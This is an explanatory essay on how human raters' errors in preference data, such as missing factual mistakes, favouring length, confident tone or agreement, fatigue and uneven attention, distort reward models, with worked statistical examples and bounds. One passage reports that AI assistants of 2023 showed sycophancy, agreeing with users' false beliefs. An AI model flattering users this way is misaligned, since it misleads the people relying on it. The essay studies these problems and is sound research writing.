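The clearest evidence of errors in one direction is now three years old. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to mark specific errors in 900 answers, most of them from models of the time such as Falcon 40B. A separate group scored the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5. They estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while getting facts wrong or misrepresenting text the user had supplied lowered it much less.

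This could mean raters care less about facts than about getting an answer, or that they do not notice the mistakes. A second experiment suggested that not noticing is at least part of the explanation. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, and collected judgements on 1,500 answers. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for the assertive answers and smaller for the hesitant ones.

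Crowd workers treated hesitant answers in the opposite way. They marked more factual errors in them than in answers written in the normal style, while the researchers found fewer. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Tone therefore made raters too trusting of assertive answers and relatively suspicious of hesitant ones.

The raters in this study were generally paying attention. When Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question, raters scored the mismatched answer lower over 97% of the time. But a mismatched answer is much easier to spot than a wrong date in a fluent summary. Raters also agreed more about whether an answer was a refusal (0.94, on another measure corrected for chance) than about whether it contained a factual error (0.64). Passing an attention check is therefore weak evidence that a rater has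 checked the facts.

Raters' general impressions also affected their judgements of accuracy. They marked the mismatched answers as less factually accurate, although the instructions had told them to judge facts without regard to the question. It seems that once people decide an answer is bad, they expect to find other things wrong with it. The same habit would lead them to expect fewer faults in a smoothly written answer.

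Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of answers, not the time or attention raters gave them. Their experiment shows that a surface feature can shift judgements of fact, but not whether raters with ten more minutes would have resisted it. The researchers also served as their own experts, which is a weakness because they had a hypothesis about the result. The often-quoted correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality is weaker evidence than the experiment, because good answers may justifiably sound more confident.

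The task format can also make it easier for raters to skip fact-checking. Raters working for Watts and colleagues said that scoring a single answer took time because they had to search online to check for false claims. They found comparisons easier because they did not have to assess every part of each answer. When human annotations showed that both answers contained invented information, raters still chose a winner in 53% of comparisons. Picking the less bad answer is reasonable, but the resulting label does not show that both answers contained invented information.

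### Longer answers, and answers that agree

Watts and colleagues also found that longer answers won somewhat more often than shorter ones. This advantage grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then shrank, possibly because some of the very long answers were gibberish. GPT-4, which judged the same pairs, chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer. The human raters favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did.

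Watts and colleagues observed this in existing answers and did not vary length, time or attention. Longer answers often contain more useful material, so preferring them is not necessarily a mistake. To show a bias, researchers would need to add words without adding value, or compare raters' choices with experts' choices on the same pairs. Watts and colleagues also noticed, on manual inspection, that people liked good formatting, everyday language and examples. A reader could endorse all of these preferences on reflection, so they are poor evidence of error unless the content is worse.

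Raters may also err by rewarding agreement with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reports that Sharma and colleagues examined existing preference data in 2023 and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Several AI assistants in use at the time also showed sycophancy, meaning they agreed with users' false or unsound beliefs. The two findings may be connected, but whether training strengthens sycophancy is a separate question.

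Again, nobody had varied how long the raters looked. Users are often right, and then raters should usually prefer the answer that agrees with them. An error would show up when raters choose between a correct answer that contradicts the user and a wrong one that agrees. Raters who know little about the subject might prefer the wrong answer because the user's belief is the only evidence they have. Others might see that it is wrong and still reward it for being polite. More time to check would help the first group but probably not the second.

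### Does tiredness, pay or effort matter?

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative or neutral over about two months. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh, which looks like fatigue. Two of the three also began to repeat labels more often, and their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9.

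Fatigue is a less certain explanation once the details are considered. Given the dataset's final mix of labels, runs of the same label would average about 1.6 tweets in random order, so a modest change in the mix could account for some of the increase in run length. Speed did not explain the decline in agreement either. The raters went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but most of the speedup came early, when agreement was still high, and tweets they disagreed on took about as long as the others.

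The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the raters had worked. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the later delays to the university calendar, since the raters were students with exams and deadlines. A kappa of 0.98 is very high for three people independently judging the mood of a tweet, so they may have been working side by side and influencing each other. If so, the early agreement was inflated, and part of the later decline was a return to the level independent raters normally reach.

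A fast rater is not necessarily a bad one, since an expert may need less time than a beginner to reach the same judgement. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept an unusually fast rater, a professional reader with an English degree, and found that removing this person changed the win rates by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. This suggests that the overall result is sound, but not that the fast judgements were good, because one rater among several has a limited effect on an average.

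None of these observations separates cause from effect, because hard items, tired people and slow reading tend to go together. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, avoided this problem by assigning conditions at random. They asked 2,784 people to check carbon emission figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to supply the correct ones.

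The extra work made people less likely to report errors and more likely to accept wrong figures. This is one of the few experiments that varied effort, and people clearly erred towards whichever answer let them move on. Bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect. Of the earlier experiments on pay that Beck and colleagues review, some found that bonuses increased engagement and others found no effect.

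Participants' attitudes mattered more than their demographics. Those sceptical of AI caught more errors, and those who liked automation accepted more bad suggestions. Beck and colleagues did not collect preferences, and checking a number in a table is simpler than choosing between two essays, but the result suggests a risk for preference data. If an interface asks raters for a written explanation only when they report a factual error, some will stop reporting factual errors, which will favour answers that contain them.

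### Could distress change what raters reward?

The material itself also puts pressure on raters. One crowd worker in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said that whether they labelled a tweet as hate speech might depend on their mood that day. Another said they had to leave the computer every half hour or so during such work. These are remarks by individuals, but they make it plausible that a rater's emotional state sometimes affects the labels.

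In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters under lasting psychological strain come to prefer answers that immediately acknowledge emotions, strongly validate the user and take longer to move on to advice. The strain might come from reading about abuse or suicide while comparing answers, or it might carry over from moderating violent content if the same people do both jobs.

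If many raters share the same working conditions, their preferences could shift together. To illustrate the size of the effect, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suppose that strain affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer on those labels. An even split across all labels would then become 53 to 47. The 20% and 15-point figures are invented, and nobody has measured either.

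The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation, where reports describe disturbing material, high workloads and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of the same strain in people who compare model answers, or of any effect on a trained model. A warm, validating model could equally result from a company's deliberate choice.

They say the hypothesis would lose much of its support if a rater's preferences stayed stable as exposure to distressing content accumulated, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. Developers could check this in their own records if they record who rated what and when. Researchers could get more convincing evidence by randomly assigning raters to an hour of either distressing or neutral material, then giving both groups the same pairs of answers to compare.

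## When does rater error average out, and when does it mislead the reward model?

Suppose 101 raters independently compare the same two answers, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each rater has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 such raters it will be right less than 0.1% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority more likely to pick the answer that raters tend to choose, whether or not it is the better one.

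An average accuracy above 50% is not enough for rater error to average out. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on three fifths of pairs and 15% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. With 101 votes on each pair, the majority will be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it still gets about 60% of pairs right. The raters in *JudgmentBench*, who picked the better answer 66.9% of the time, could have been right more often than not on every pair, or mostly wrong on some of them.

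Developers rarely collect many votes on the same pair of answers, so the averaging happens when the reward model is trained on labels from many similar pairs. If one rater misses an error in a lease summary and another wrongly suspects an error in a contract summary, the two mistakes tend to cancel. Mistakes don't average out when they follow a pattern that repeats across pairs and that the reward model can detect, such as favouring answers of a certain length or tone.

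One remedy for noise is to give each rater a separate reliability multiplier. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes such methods, in which a rater with a multiplier near zero chooses almost at random and so has little influence on the final scores. This works well against a few careless raters but does much less when a rater's reliability varies from pair to pair, and it could even backfire. If one rater in five checks the facts and the other four follow the smoother prose, the checkers will often disagree with the scores that best fit everybody's votes, and the method may then treat them as unreliable.

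### Noticing polish more than accuracy

Raters can also mislead a reward model when they favour only good qualities but give some of them too little weight. In this illustration, an answer gains 2 points of true value for being accurate and 1 for being polished. Raters respond to the full difference in polish between two answers but only a quarter of the difference in accuracy, because facts take longer to check.

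| Answer | True value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and polished | 3 | 1.5 |
| Accurate but plain | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong but polished | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 0 |

The learned reward ranks the polished wrong answer above the plain accurate one, even though raters in this example give polish exactly the weight it deserves. When two answers differ only in accuracy, the accurate one still wins 62% of the votes, so a developer who looked only at such pairs would conclude that raters are noisy but basically sound. But when accuracy and polish conflict, the plain accurate answer wins 38% of the votes instead of the 73% it should win.

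Collecting more labels would only make the estimates of the wrong weights more precise. The order flips whenever raters respond to less than half of the accuracy difference, so a moderate imbalance in their attention is enough to flip it.

The theory of limited attention gives the log odds of a rater's choice as η + βΔ, where η is the default, β is the attention multiplier and Δ is the true difference between the answers. In the conflicting pair, Δ is 1 in favour of the accurate answer, but the log odds of choosing that answer are −0.5. Since β cannot be negative, the equation fits this pair only if η favours the polished answer. Raters who seem to prefer polish may therefore be failing to notice something else.

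Held-out labels from the same raters would not expose this error, because the learned reward in the table reproduces every vote share exactly.

### When no single score fits the votes

Inattention does far less damage when it is uniform across pairs of answers than when it varies. If raters responded to only a quarter of every difference, the four answers would get learned rewards of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, in the right order. Xing proves more generally that when β is the same for every pair and there is no default, the fitted reward is the true one multiplied by β. The ranking stays the same, but the developer needs more labels to detect the smaller gaps, and the reward counts for less against the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

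A single score can also represent a constant preference for some feature. If raters give every answer with bullet points a bonus, the reward model learns β times the true value plus the bonus. It then ranks a worse answer with bullet points above a better one without them whenever the bonus is larger than the part of the true difference that raters notice.

When β varies from pair to pair, a single score per answer may no longer reproduce the vote shares, because such scores require log odds to add up. If A beats B by log odds of 1 and B beats C by 2, then A must beat C by 3. Equivalently, the log odds around any loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, must sum to zero. Xing shows that a single score per answer can reproduce all the vote shares if and only if every loop meets this condition.

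Passing the test is weak evidence that the scores are right. The accuracy-and-polish example passes, and so would a dataset with no human judgement in it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a single score always fits if the chosen and rejected answers to each request come independently from two sources. A developer could arrange this by taking every chosen answer from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. An answer's score would then be the log of how many times more likely the strong model is to write it than the weak one.

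### Three answers in the wrong order

Developers fit the Bradley–Terry model whether or not the votes pass the loop test. Xing gives an example in which the fitted model ranks the second-best answer first, even though most raters pick the better answer in each pair.

Answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters have no defaults, but they find B and C much easier to tell apart than the other pairs. The symbol ε stands for a small number, set to 0.1 to calculate the vote shares in the table.

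| Pair | True difference | β | Log odds for the better answer | Vote share | Log odds after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 52.5% | −2/3 ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 52.5% | 8/3 ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 62.2% | 10/3 ε |

The loop test fails, because A should beat C by ε + 5ε = 6ε and beats it by only ε. The fit has to compromise. When vote shares are close to 50%, Bradley–Terry fitting is almost the same as choosing the scores with the smallest total squared error in log odds. Setting C's score to 0 and writing a and b for the other two, the quantity to minimise is

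(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

if raters compare each pair equally often. At the minimum, the slope with respect to a and the slope with respect to b are both zero, which gives

2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε

The solution is a = 8/3 ε and b = 10/3 ε, so the fit scores B above A, although A is better and 52.5% of raters chose it over B. The fit spreads the inconsistency of 5ε over the loop and misses each of the three log odds by 5/3 ε, which is enough to reverse A's narrow lead over B.

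The reversal occurs because the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total share of the votes when raters compare all pairs equally often. A gets 52.5% against both B and C, for a total of 105 points. B gets 47.5% against A and 62.2% against C, for a total of 109.7, so its clear win over C puts it first despite its narrow loss to A. If ε increases while the 1:1:5 pattern stays the same, the reversal disappears once ε passes about 0.63, when A wins about 65% of the votes in both its comparisons.

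The outcome also depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare, and how often. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no set of scores fits the votes exactly, fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives the scores whose predicted vote shares are closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In Xing's example, comparing A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs restores the right order, without any change in the raters' attention or opinions.

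How often this happens in real reward models is unknown. The example requires β to be ten times as large for one pair as for another. In the tilted-line experiment, sensitivity varied sixfold, but between people rather than between pairs. Many preference datasets contain only one pair of answers for each request, so comparisons can form a loop only indirectly, when the reward model treats answers to different requests as similar. Uneven attention to features, as in the accuracy-and-polish example, does not require a loop and is probably the more common danger.

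### Why choices alone cannot separate value from attention

Xing shows that choices do not contain enough information to estimate attention and defaults along with value, so a better statistical model would not solve these problems. A 55–45 vote for A can come, as before, from a small difference that raters see clearly or a large one that they barely notice. It can also arise when A is worse by 2, if raters respond to half of that difference and a default of 1.2 pulls them towards A. The log odds are then 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, which gives A 55% of the vote.

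Likewise, for any number of answers, and whatever true values and attention multipliers someone proposes, some set of defaults will reproduce the observed vote shares exactly. Neither more votes nor a larger reward model can show which explanation is correct, because they all predict the same votes.

If defaults were ruled out, so that raters' choices depended only on the true difference between answers, however weakly, most raters would choose the better answer in every pair. The majorities would then reveal the order of the answers, but not the size of each difference. In the three-answer example, a developer who had many votes on each pair and was sure there were no defaults would do better to count majorities than to fit scores.

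The problem is older than language models. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered a machine that tries to work out what a person wants from their behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, given a suitable account of how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this, because "this person wants nothing and just acts like this" is simpler than any realistic account of human goals and biases. Every realistic account also has a reversed version of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and reliably acts against those wants.

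Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs assumptions about people that it cannot learn by observing them. Xing's equation already includes one that is sensible but not established by the votes. It assumes that β is never negative, which means that seeing more of the real difference never pushes a rater towards the worse answer.

Researchers can learn more by collecting something other than choices between two answers. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices cannot reveal whether people's opinions of different options are correlated, and proposes asking for the best of three instead. *Time will tell* (2018) uses response times. It treats A as preferred to B if, at every moment after the question appears, at least as many people have chosen A as have chosen B. This avoids assuming a particular noise distribution, but it relies on strong preferences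 producing fast choices. Someone who picks the smoother summary at a glance also chooses quickly, so researchers using this criterion could mistake a default for a preference.

### Do votes on Chatbot Arena fit a single score?

The loop test can at least show whether real votes are consistent with one score per option. Xing applied it to Arena's public leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Here each option is a whole model rather than a single answer. From 57,477 votes, Xing dropped the 31% that were ties, then kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

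Xing measured the cyclic share, the fraction of the squared log odds that no set of scores could reproduce. It is 31% in the three-answer example and was 4.2% in the Arena votes. Some misfit would appear by chance even if a single score were correct, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and rarely reached the observed 4.2% (p = 0.008).

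The failure is statistically clear but small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, of which Xing attributes roughly 0.0013 to real misfit rather than chance. Predicting a 50% vote share when the true share is 52% would lose about as much information as this misfit.

The result also depends on how ties are treated. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06, and it disappeared when pairs with fewer votes were also included. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties on such platforms depend more on the question than on the models. Ties were 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made little difference. Leaving ties out of the rating updates improved predictions of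 later votes by 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. That supports dropping them. But a visitor who cannot see an important difference may well vote for a tie, so dropping ties could also remove some of the inattention that the test is meant to detect.

Uneven attention is only one possible cause of the misfit. Suppose three models have true scores of 4, 2 and 0, and visitors are equally attentive to every pair, but one vote in five is a random click. The log odds between neighbouring models fall from 2 to 1.42, and those between the best and worst fall from 4 to 2.05. The two smaller gaps add up to 2.84 rather than 2.05, so the loop fails the test, though the models are still in the right order. The numbers would be the same if, instead of random clicks, a fifth of the questions were so easy that all three models did equally well. Both are plausible on a site open to everyone. *Challenges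 in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) notes that Arena's filters were aimed more at bots than at careless votes. Xing also acknowledges that combining votes from different people and questions could produce the misfit.

A much larger study is evidence against the simplest version of the attention explanation. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that votes between models with similar answers were more lopsided than their scores implied. If such models were hard to tell apart, those votes should have been closer to even than the scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Log odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted between versions of the same model, and 1.26 times as large between different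 sizes of one generation.

Random clicks and easy questions could explain part of this, because they shrink large gaps more than small ones and related models tend to have similar scores. However, the excess remained when Bakshi and colleagues compared pairs of related models with pairs of unrelated models that had similar score gaps. They suggest that people comparing near-copies concentrate on the few details that differ, which makes the near-copies easier to rank. Alternatively, voters may have different tastes, which related models satisfy or fail to satisfy together.

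Related models tied more often than unrelated ones, in 44% of votes against 35%. If visitors who saw no difference voted for a tie, dropping ties would leave mainly those who saw a difference, and the remaining votes would look decisive. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with ties included, and the figure for related models fell from 1.37 to about 1.2. This selection of voters may account for some of the effect, but apparently not all of it.

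These results contradict the idea that similar answers are always harder to judge, but they are consistent with Xing's equation, which allows β to be larger for similar pairs. If two summaries differ only in the notice period, a rater can hardly miss the difference. Bakshi and colleagues found that similar wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did, which fits this explanation. But Xing's equation is compatible with either result, so neither gives it much support. To test it properly, researchers would have to predict, before looking at the votes, which pairs need more effort.

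The leaderboard barely changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the relationships between models. No model moved more than three places, no related pair swapped order, and nothing like the three-answer reversal occurred. The leaderboard also doesn't show what happens in a reward model, which scores individual answers to a given request. The closest evidence comes from an older dataset of human choices between summaries, where log odds between two summaries by the same model were 1.17 times as large as predicted. This pattern was not clear in the training portion of the data alone.

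### How accurate does a model of the rater have to be?

Every method of learning from human choices assumes something about how people choose, and the assumption is never exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much damage a small mistake in that assumption can do. They studied demonstrations, in which a person steers a vehicle or moves through a grid, rather than comparisons of text.

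In the worst case, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the maximum possible. However, the proof constructs such a person by changing behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, and real people have no reason to deviate from the model at precisely those actions.

Under a smoothness condition, Hong and colleagues get a reassuring result:

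expected squared error in reward ≤ (2/c) × model error

The model error is the average KL divergence between people's actual choice probabilities and those the model predicts. The constant c measures how sharply choices depend on the reward. If c is not too small, improving the model of the person steadily tightens the limit on the error in the learned reward.

Hong and colleagues checked this in simulation and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed near-perfect play therefore inferred the wrong landing spot. As the researchers added more of the players' real habits to the assumed model, the error shrank, with no sudden failures.

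The result is only partly reassuring for language models, for two reasons. First, for a rater with attention multiplier β, c can be at most β²/4, so the guarantee is weakest for the least attentive raters. Second, Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a unique true reward if the model of the person were correct, and this assumption fails when defaults and attention are unknown. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats partial identifiability and misspecification together and derives exact conditions under which a wrong model of behaviour leads to wrong conclusions about the reward.

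Mistakes in people's choices can even help an algorithm infer what they want, if its model of the person accounts for them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this by simulating people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. In one simulation, a car had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whether or not they cared strongly about speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about that preference. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. The algorithm, which was given how far ahead each driver planned, learned far more from the short-sighted drivers.

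A rater who never made a mistake would choose the better of two answers every time, whether the gap in quality was 1 or 3. A rater with ordinary Bradley–Terry noise chooses the better answer more often when the gap is 3, so repeated choices reveal the size of the gap as well as its direction. Reward models depend on this information, so noise is useful to them as long as it varies with the gap in the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes.

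Chan and colleagues' algorithm did very badly when it treated biased people as merely noisy. The result could be worse than if it had kept its initial guess and not used their behaviour at all. But modelling people as short-sighted often worked better than the standard assumption of random noise, even when exactly how short-sighted they were was unknown.

The accuracy-and-polish example shows why a rough correction can work. The learned weight on accuracy is 0.5, while the true weight is 2. A developer who knew that raters respond to a quarter of the accuracy difference could multiply the learned weight by four to recover the true one. A developer who wrongly estimated the fraction at a third would get 1.5, which is too low but still enough to rank the plain accurate answer above the polished wrong one. Any estimate below a half would rank these two answers correctly. The preference labels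 alone cannot provide this estimate, so someone has to fact-check at least a sample of the answers.

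## Is there an error that more labels cannot remove?

Cao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Bottleneck* that collecting more labels reduces error only up to a point. Cao models the rater as a communication channel with limited capacity and derives a minimum error that depends on the channel but not on the size of the dataset. If the channel and the complexity of people's values stay the same, Cao writes, "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". The inequality behind this result is standard, but the situation it describes differs from ordinary RLHF in one important way.

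### The rater as a channel

Cao's channel has two stages between a hidden target, which the feedback is supposed to convey, and the recorded label. The rater first forms a judgement that reflects the target more or less well, then records that judgement, for instance by clicking A or B. Either stage can lose information. If a rater cares about the notice period in a lease but never looks it up, the information is lost at the first stage. If another rater spots an error in the notice period but can only click A or B, the reason for the choice is lost at the second.

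The capacity of a stage is the most information, in bits, that it can carry in one use. A click on one of two buttons carries at most one bit, and less if the rater sometimes clicks the wrong button. If a rater picks the better of two answers 73% of the time, each click carries only about 0.16 bits of information on which answer is better.

A later stage cannot restore information that an earlier stage lost (the data processing inequality), so the whole channel has at most the capacity of its narrower stage. If a rater's judgement contains five bits and the form accepts one, the developer receives at most one. A form with more options might help in that case, but more reading time would not. More options would be useless if the rater had hardly looked at the answers.

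### From capacity to a minimum error

Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. Suppose someone has to identify one of M equally likely possibilities. They begin with log₂ M bits of uncertainty, and to be right most of the time they must receive nearly that much information. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the standard form, which in bits is

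chance of error ≥ 1 − (information received + 1) / log₂ M

The extra 1 allows for the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, which is never more than one bit.

Cao applies this to a set of M possible targets that call for different behaviour. If acting on the wrong target costs at least L, and the channel has capacity C, then

average loss ≥ L × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. With 1,024 possible targets, log₂ M is 10 bits. If a mistake costs 1 and the learner receives one binary label, the loss is at least 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

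The real minimum error rate in this example is even higher. A binary label has only two possible values, so the learner can make at most two different guesses. It can therefore be right in at most 2 of the 1,024 cases, an error rate of at least 99.8%. The limit from Fano's inequality is easy to calculate but often far from exact.

For a single comparison between two answers, Cao's formula sets no lower limit on the error, because M is 2, log₂ M is 1, and the right-hand side is never above zero. Scarlett and Cevher recommend a sharper version of the inequality for this case. For the rater who conveys 0.16 bits, it gives a minimum error of 27%, which is that rater's own error rate.

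The floor therefore depends heavily on how many targets the analyst assumes. Reducing the loss to 0.1 requires a channel capacity of at least 8 bits with 1,024 targets and 17 bits with about a million. Cao treats log M as a measure of how complex people's values are, and infers that a model serving many groups needs a proportionally better channel. But nobody has counted the targets in a real alignment problem. In proofs of this kind, mathematicians choose a set of possibilities that are hard to tell apart, and Scarlett and Cevher call this choice "somewhat of an art".

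### A ceiling that stays high

Cao pairs the floor with an upper limit on the loss, using a standard result called a PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average loss on new cases ≤ average training loss + √((K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of training examples, and K is the KL divergence between the learner's final distribution over models and one fixed before the learner received any data. The square root is the slack in the guarantee, and it shrinks towards zero as data accumulates if K grows more slowly than m.

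To bring in capacity, Cao replaces K with a limit on its average size:

average K ≤ m × (C + I) + other terms

where I is the information that the context alone gives about the target. This limit grows in proportion to m, so when it goes into the square root, m cancels and the slack never falls below √((C + I) / 2). The formula uses natural units, in which one bit is 0.69. At a capacity of one bit, the slack stays above 0.59 even with unlimited data, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. Above about 2.9 bits, the slack exceeds 1 and the guarantee is empty. That is the version for averages. Cao's high-probability version is weaker, because allowing a 5% chance of failure in this step keeps the slack above 2.6.

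The guarantee is also weaker for a better rater, because the slack grows with the rater's capacity. This odd result comes from replacing K with the largest value it could have on average. It does not mean that learning stalls or that careful raters do harm.

Cao acknowledges that the floor and the ceiling apply to the same loss only under matched conditions. One way to meet those conditions is to score the learner by the expected true loss for each piece of feedback. To calculate that loss, a developer would need to know how feedback relates to the hidden target, which is most of what the developer is trying to learn.

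### One label per target, or many?

The error floor in Cao's theorem does not depend on the size of the dataset because each hidden target comes with exactly one piece of feedback. The learner acts on that feedback, and the next example has a new target. Earlier examples may teach the learner how to interpret a click, but each new click still carries at most one bit. This setup fairly describes an assistant that must guess what a new user wants from a single thumbs-up.

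Ordinary RLHF works differently. Many labels concern the same target, such as a shared standard for good summaries, and the trained policy then answers new requests for which it sees no label. Scarlett and Cevher work through the case of n binary labels that all concern one target. These labels can carry at most n bits between them, so

chance of error ≥ 1 − (n + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 targets, the floor is 0.8 for one label, 0.5 for four and zero for nine. Ten perfect labels are enough to identify the target if each answer halves the list of candidates. The labels have to answer different questions, because a perfect rater who answers the same question ten times still leaves 512 candidates.

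When raters are imperfect, the error floor still falls to zero, but this takes more labels. The following figures assume that labels are independent once the target is fixed and that raters are equally likely to err in either direction.

| Share of labels that are correct | Information per label | Labels needed for the floor to reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 9 |
| 88% | 0.47 bits | 20 |
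| 73% | 0.16 bits | 57 |
| 60% | 0.029 bits | 310 |
| 55% | 0.0072 bits | 1,246 |

These numbers are minimums, and a real learner would need more. But Cao's main claim fails in every row, because extra labels remove the error floor even though capacity and the number of possible targets stay fixed.

A version of the claim does hold if all the labels depend on one shared judgement. Suppose raters' only source of information about a ten-bit target is a shared briefing that contains five bits about it. However many labels they produce, the error rate is at least 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Similarly, if a developer shows raters the summaries but not the lease, every label lacks the same facts. Cao's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that each piece of feedback passes through the channel independently. To establish a permanent error floor, researchers would have to show that raters share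 the same gaps.

### How many labels does inattention cost?

Xing uses the same inequality but adds up the information from all the labels, and so reaches a different conclusion from Cao. In Xing's version, the limit on learning is the total information that raters' attention lets through. Suppose one answer is better than the other by δ, and the learner only has to find out which. If there is no default and the attention multiplier β is known, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(β²δ²), so halving β quadruples it.

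The next table shows this for δ = 1 and a 5% chance of error. The last column gives approximate values for a simple majority vote.

| β | Share of labels that are correct | Xing's minimum | Labels needed for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 14 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 325 | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | about 32,400 | about 108,000 |
| 0 | 50% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

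More labels therefore help whenever β is above zero, although the number needed can be impractically large. Because β can be arbitrarily close to zero, nobody can guarantee in advance that a given number of labels will be enough. A developer who wants such a guarantee needs some evidence that raters are at least minimally attentive.

Xing's formula, which holds when β is small, makes the information in one label proportional to β². A careful comparison that takes ten times as long as a quick one therefore gives more information per hour only if it raises β by a factor of more than about 3.2, the square root of ten. In the same formula, a strong default also reduces the information in each label. If habit alone would lead raters to choose one answer 88% of the time, each label carries only 42% as much information as it would without the habit, even if the developer knows about the habit and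 corrects for it.

Choosing which pairs to label by how evenly the votes split could send much of a labelling budget to the questions raters are least able to answer. Statisticians often regard pairs with nearly even votes as the most informative, which is right under the Bradley–Terry model because a small change in the reward gap moves the vote share most when the vote is close to 50%. But if the vote is even because raters cannot see the difference, another label adds almost no information.

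### Feedback that goes wrong on some requests

Raters may also be reliable on most requests and unreliable on a few that nobody has identified. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, studies a learner that has to distinguish two possible worlds. The worlds differ only on a fraction α of requests. On those, raters pick a given answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. If mistaking one world for the other costs γ, the expected loss after n labels is at least

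(γ/4) × e^(−nακ)

where κ is approximately 8ε² when ε is small.

In the formula, the floor falls exponentially as labels accumulate, which is the opposite of the need for "exponentially many samples" that the abstract of the current version describes. Suppose the two worlds differ on 1% of requests, ε is 0.1 and a mistake has a loss of 1. The floor is then 0.25 with no labels, 0.11 after 1,000 and 0.01 after about 4,000. The number of labels needed grows as 1/(αε²), which can be large but is not exponential.

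Gaikwad also claims that a "calibration oracle", which flags the problem requests, overcomes the exponential barrier. With the numbers above, the method that uses it needs about 23,000 requests to reduce the loss to 0.01, and that number also grows as 1/(αε²). The oracle mainly reduces rating effort, because only about 230 of the 23,000 requests would be flagged and raters could skip the rest.

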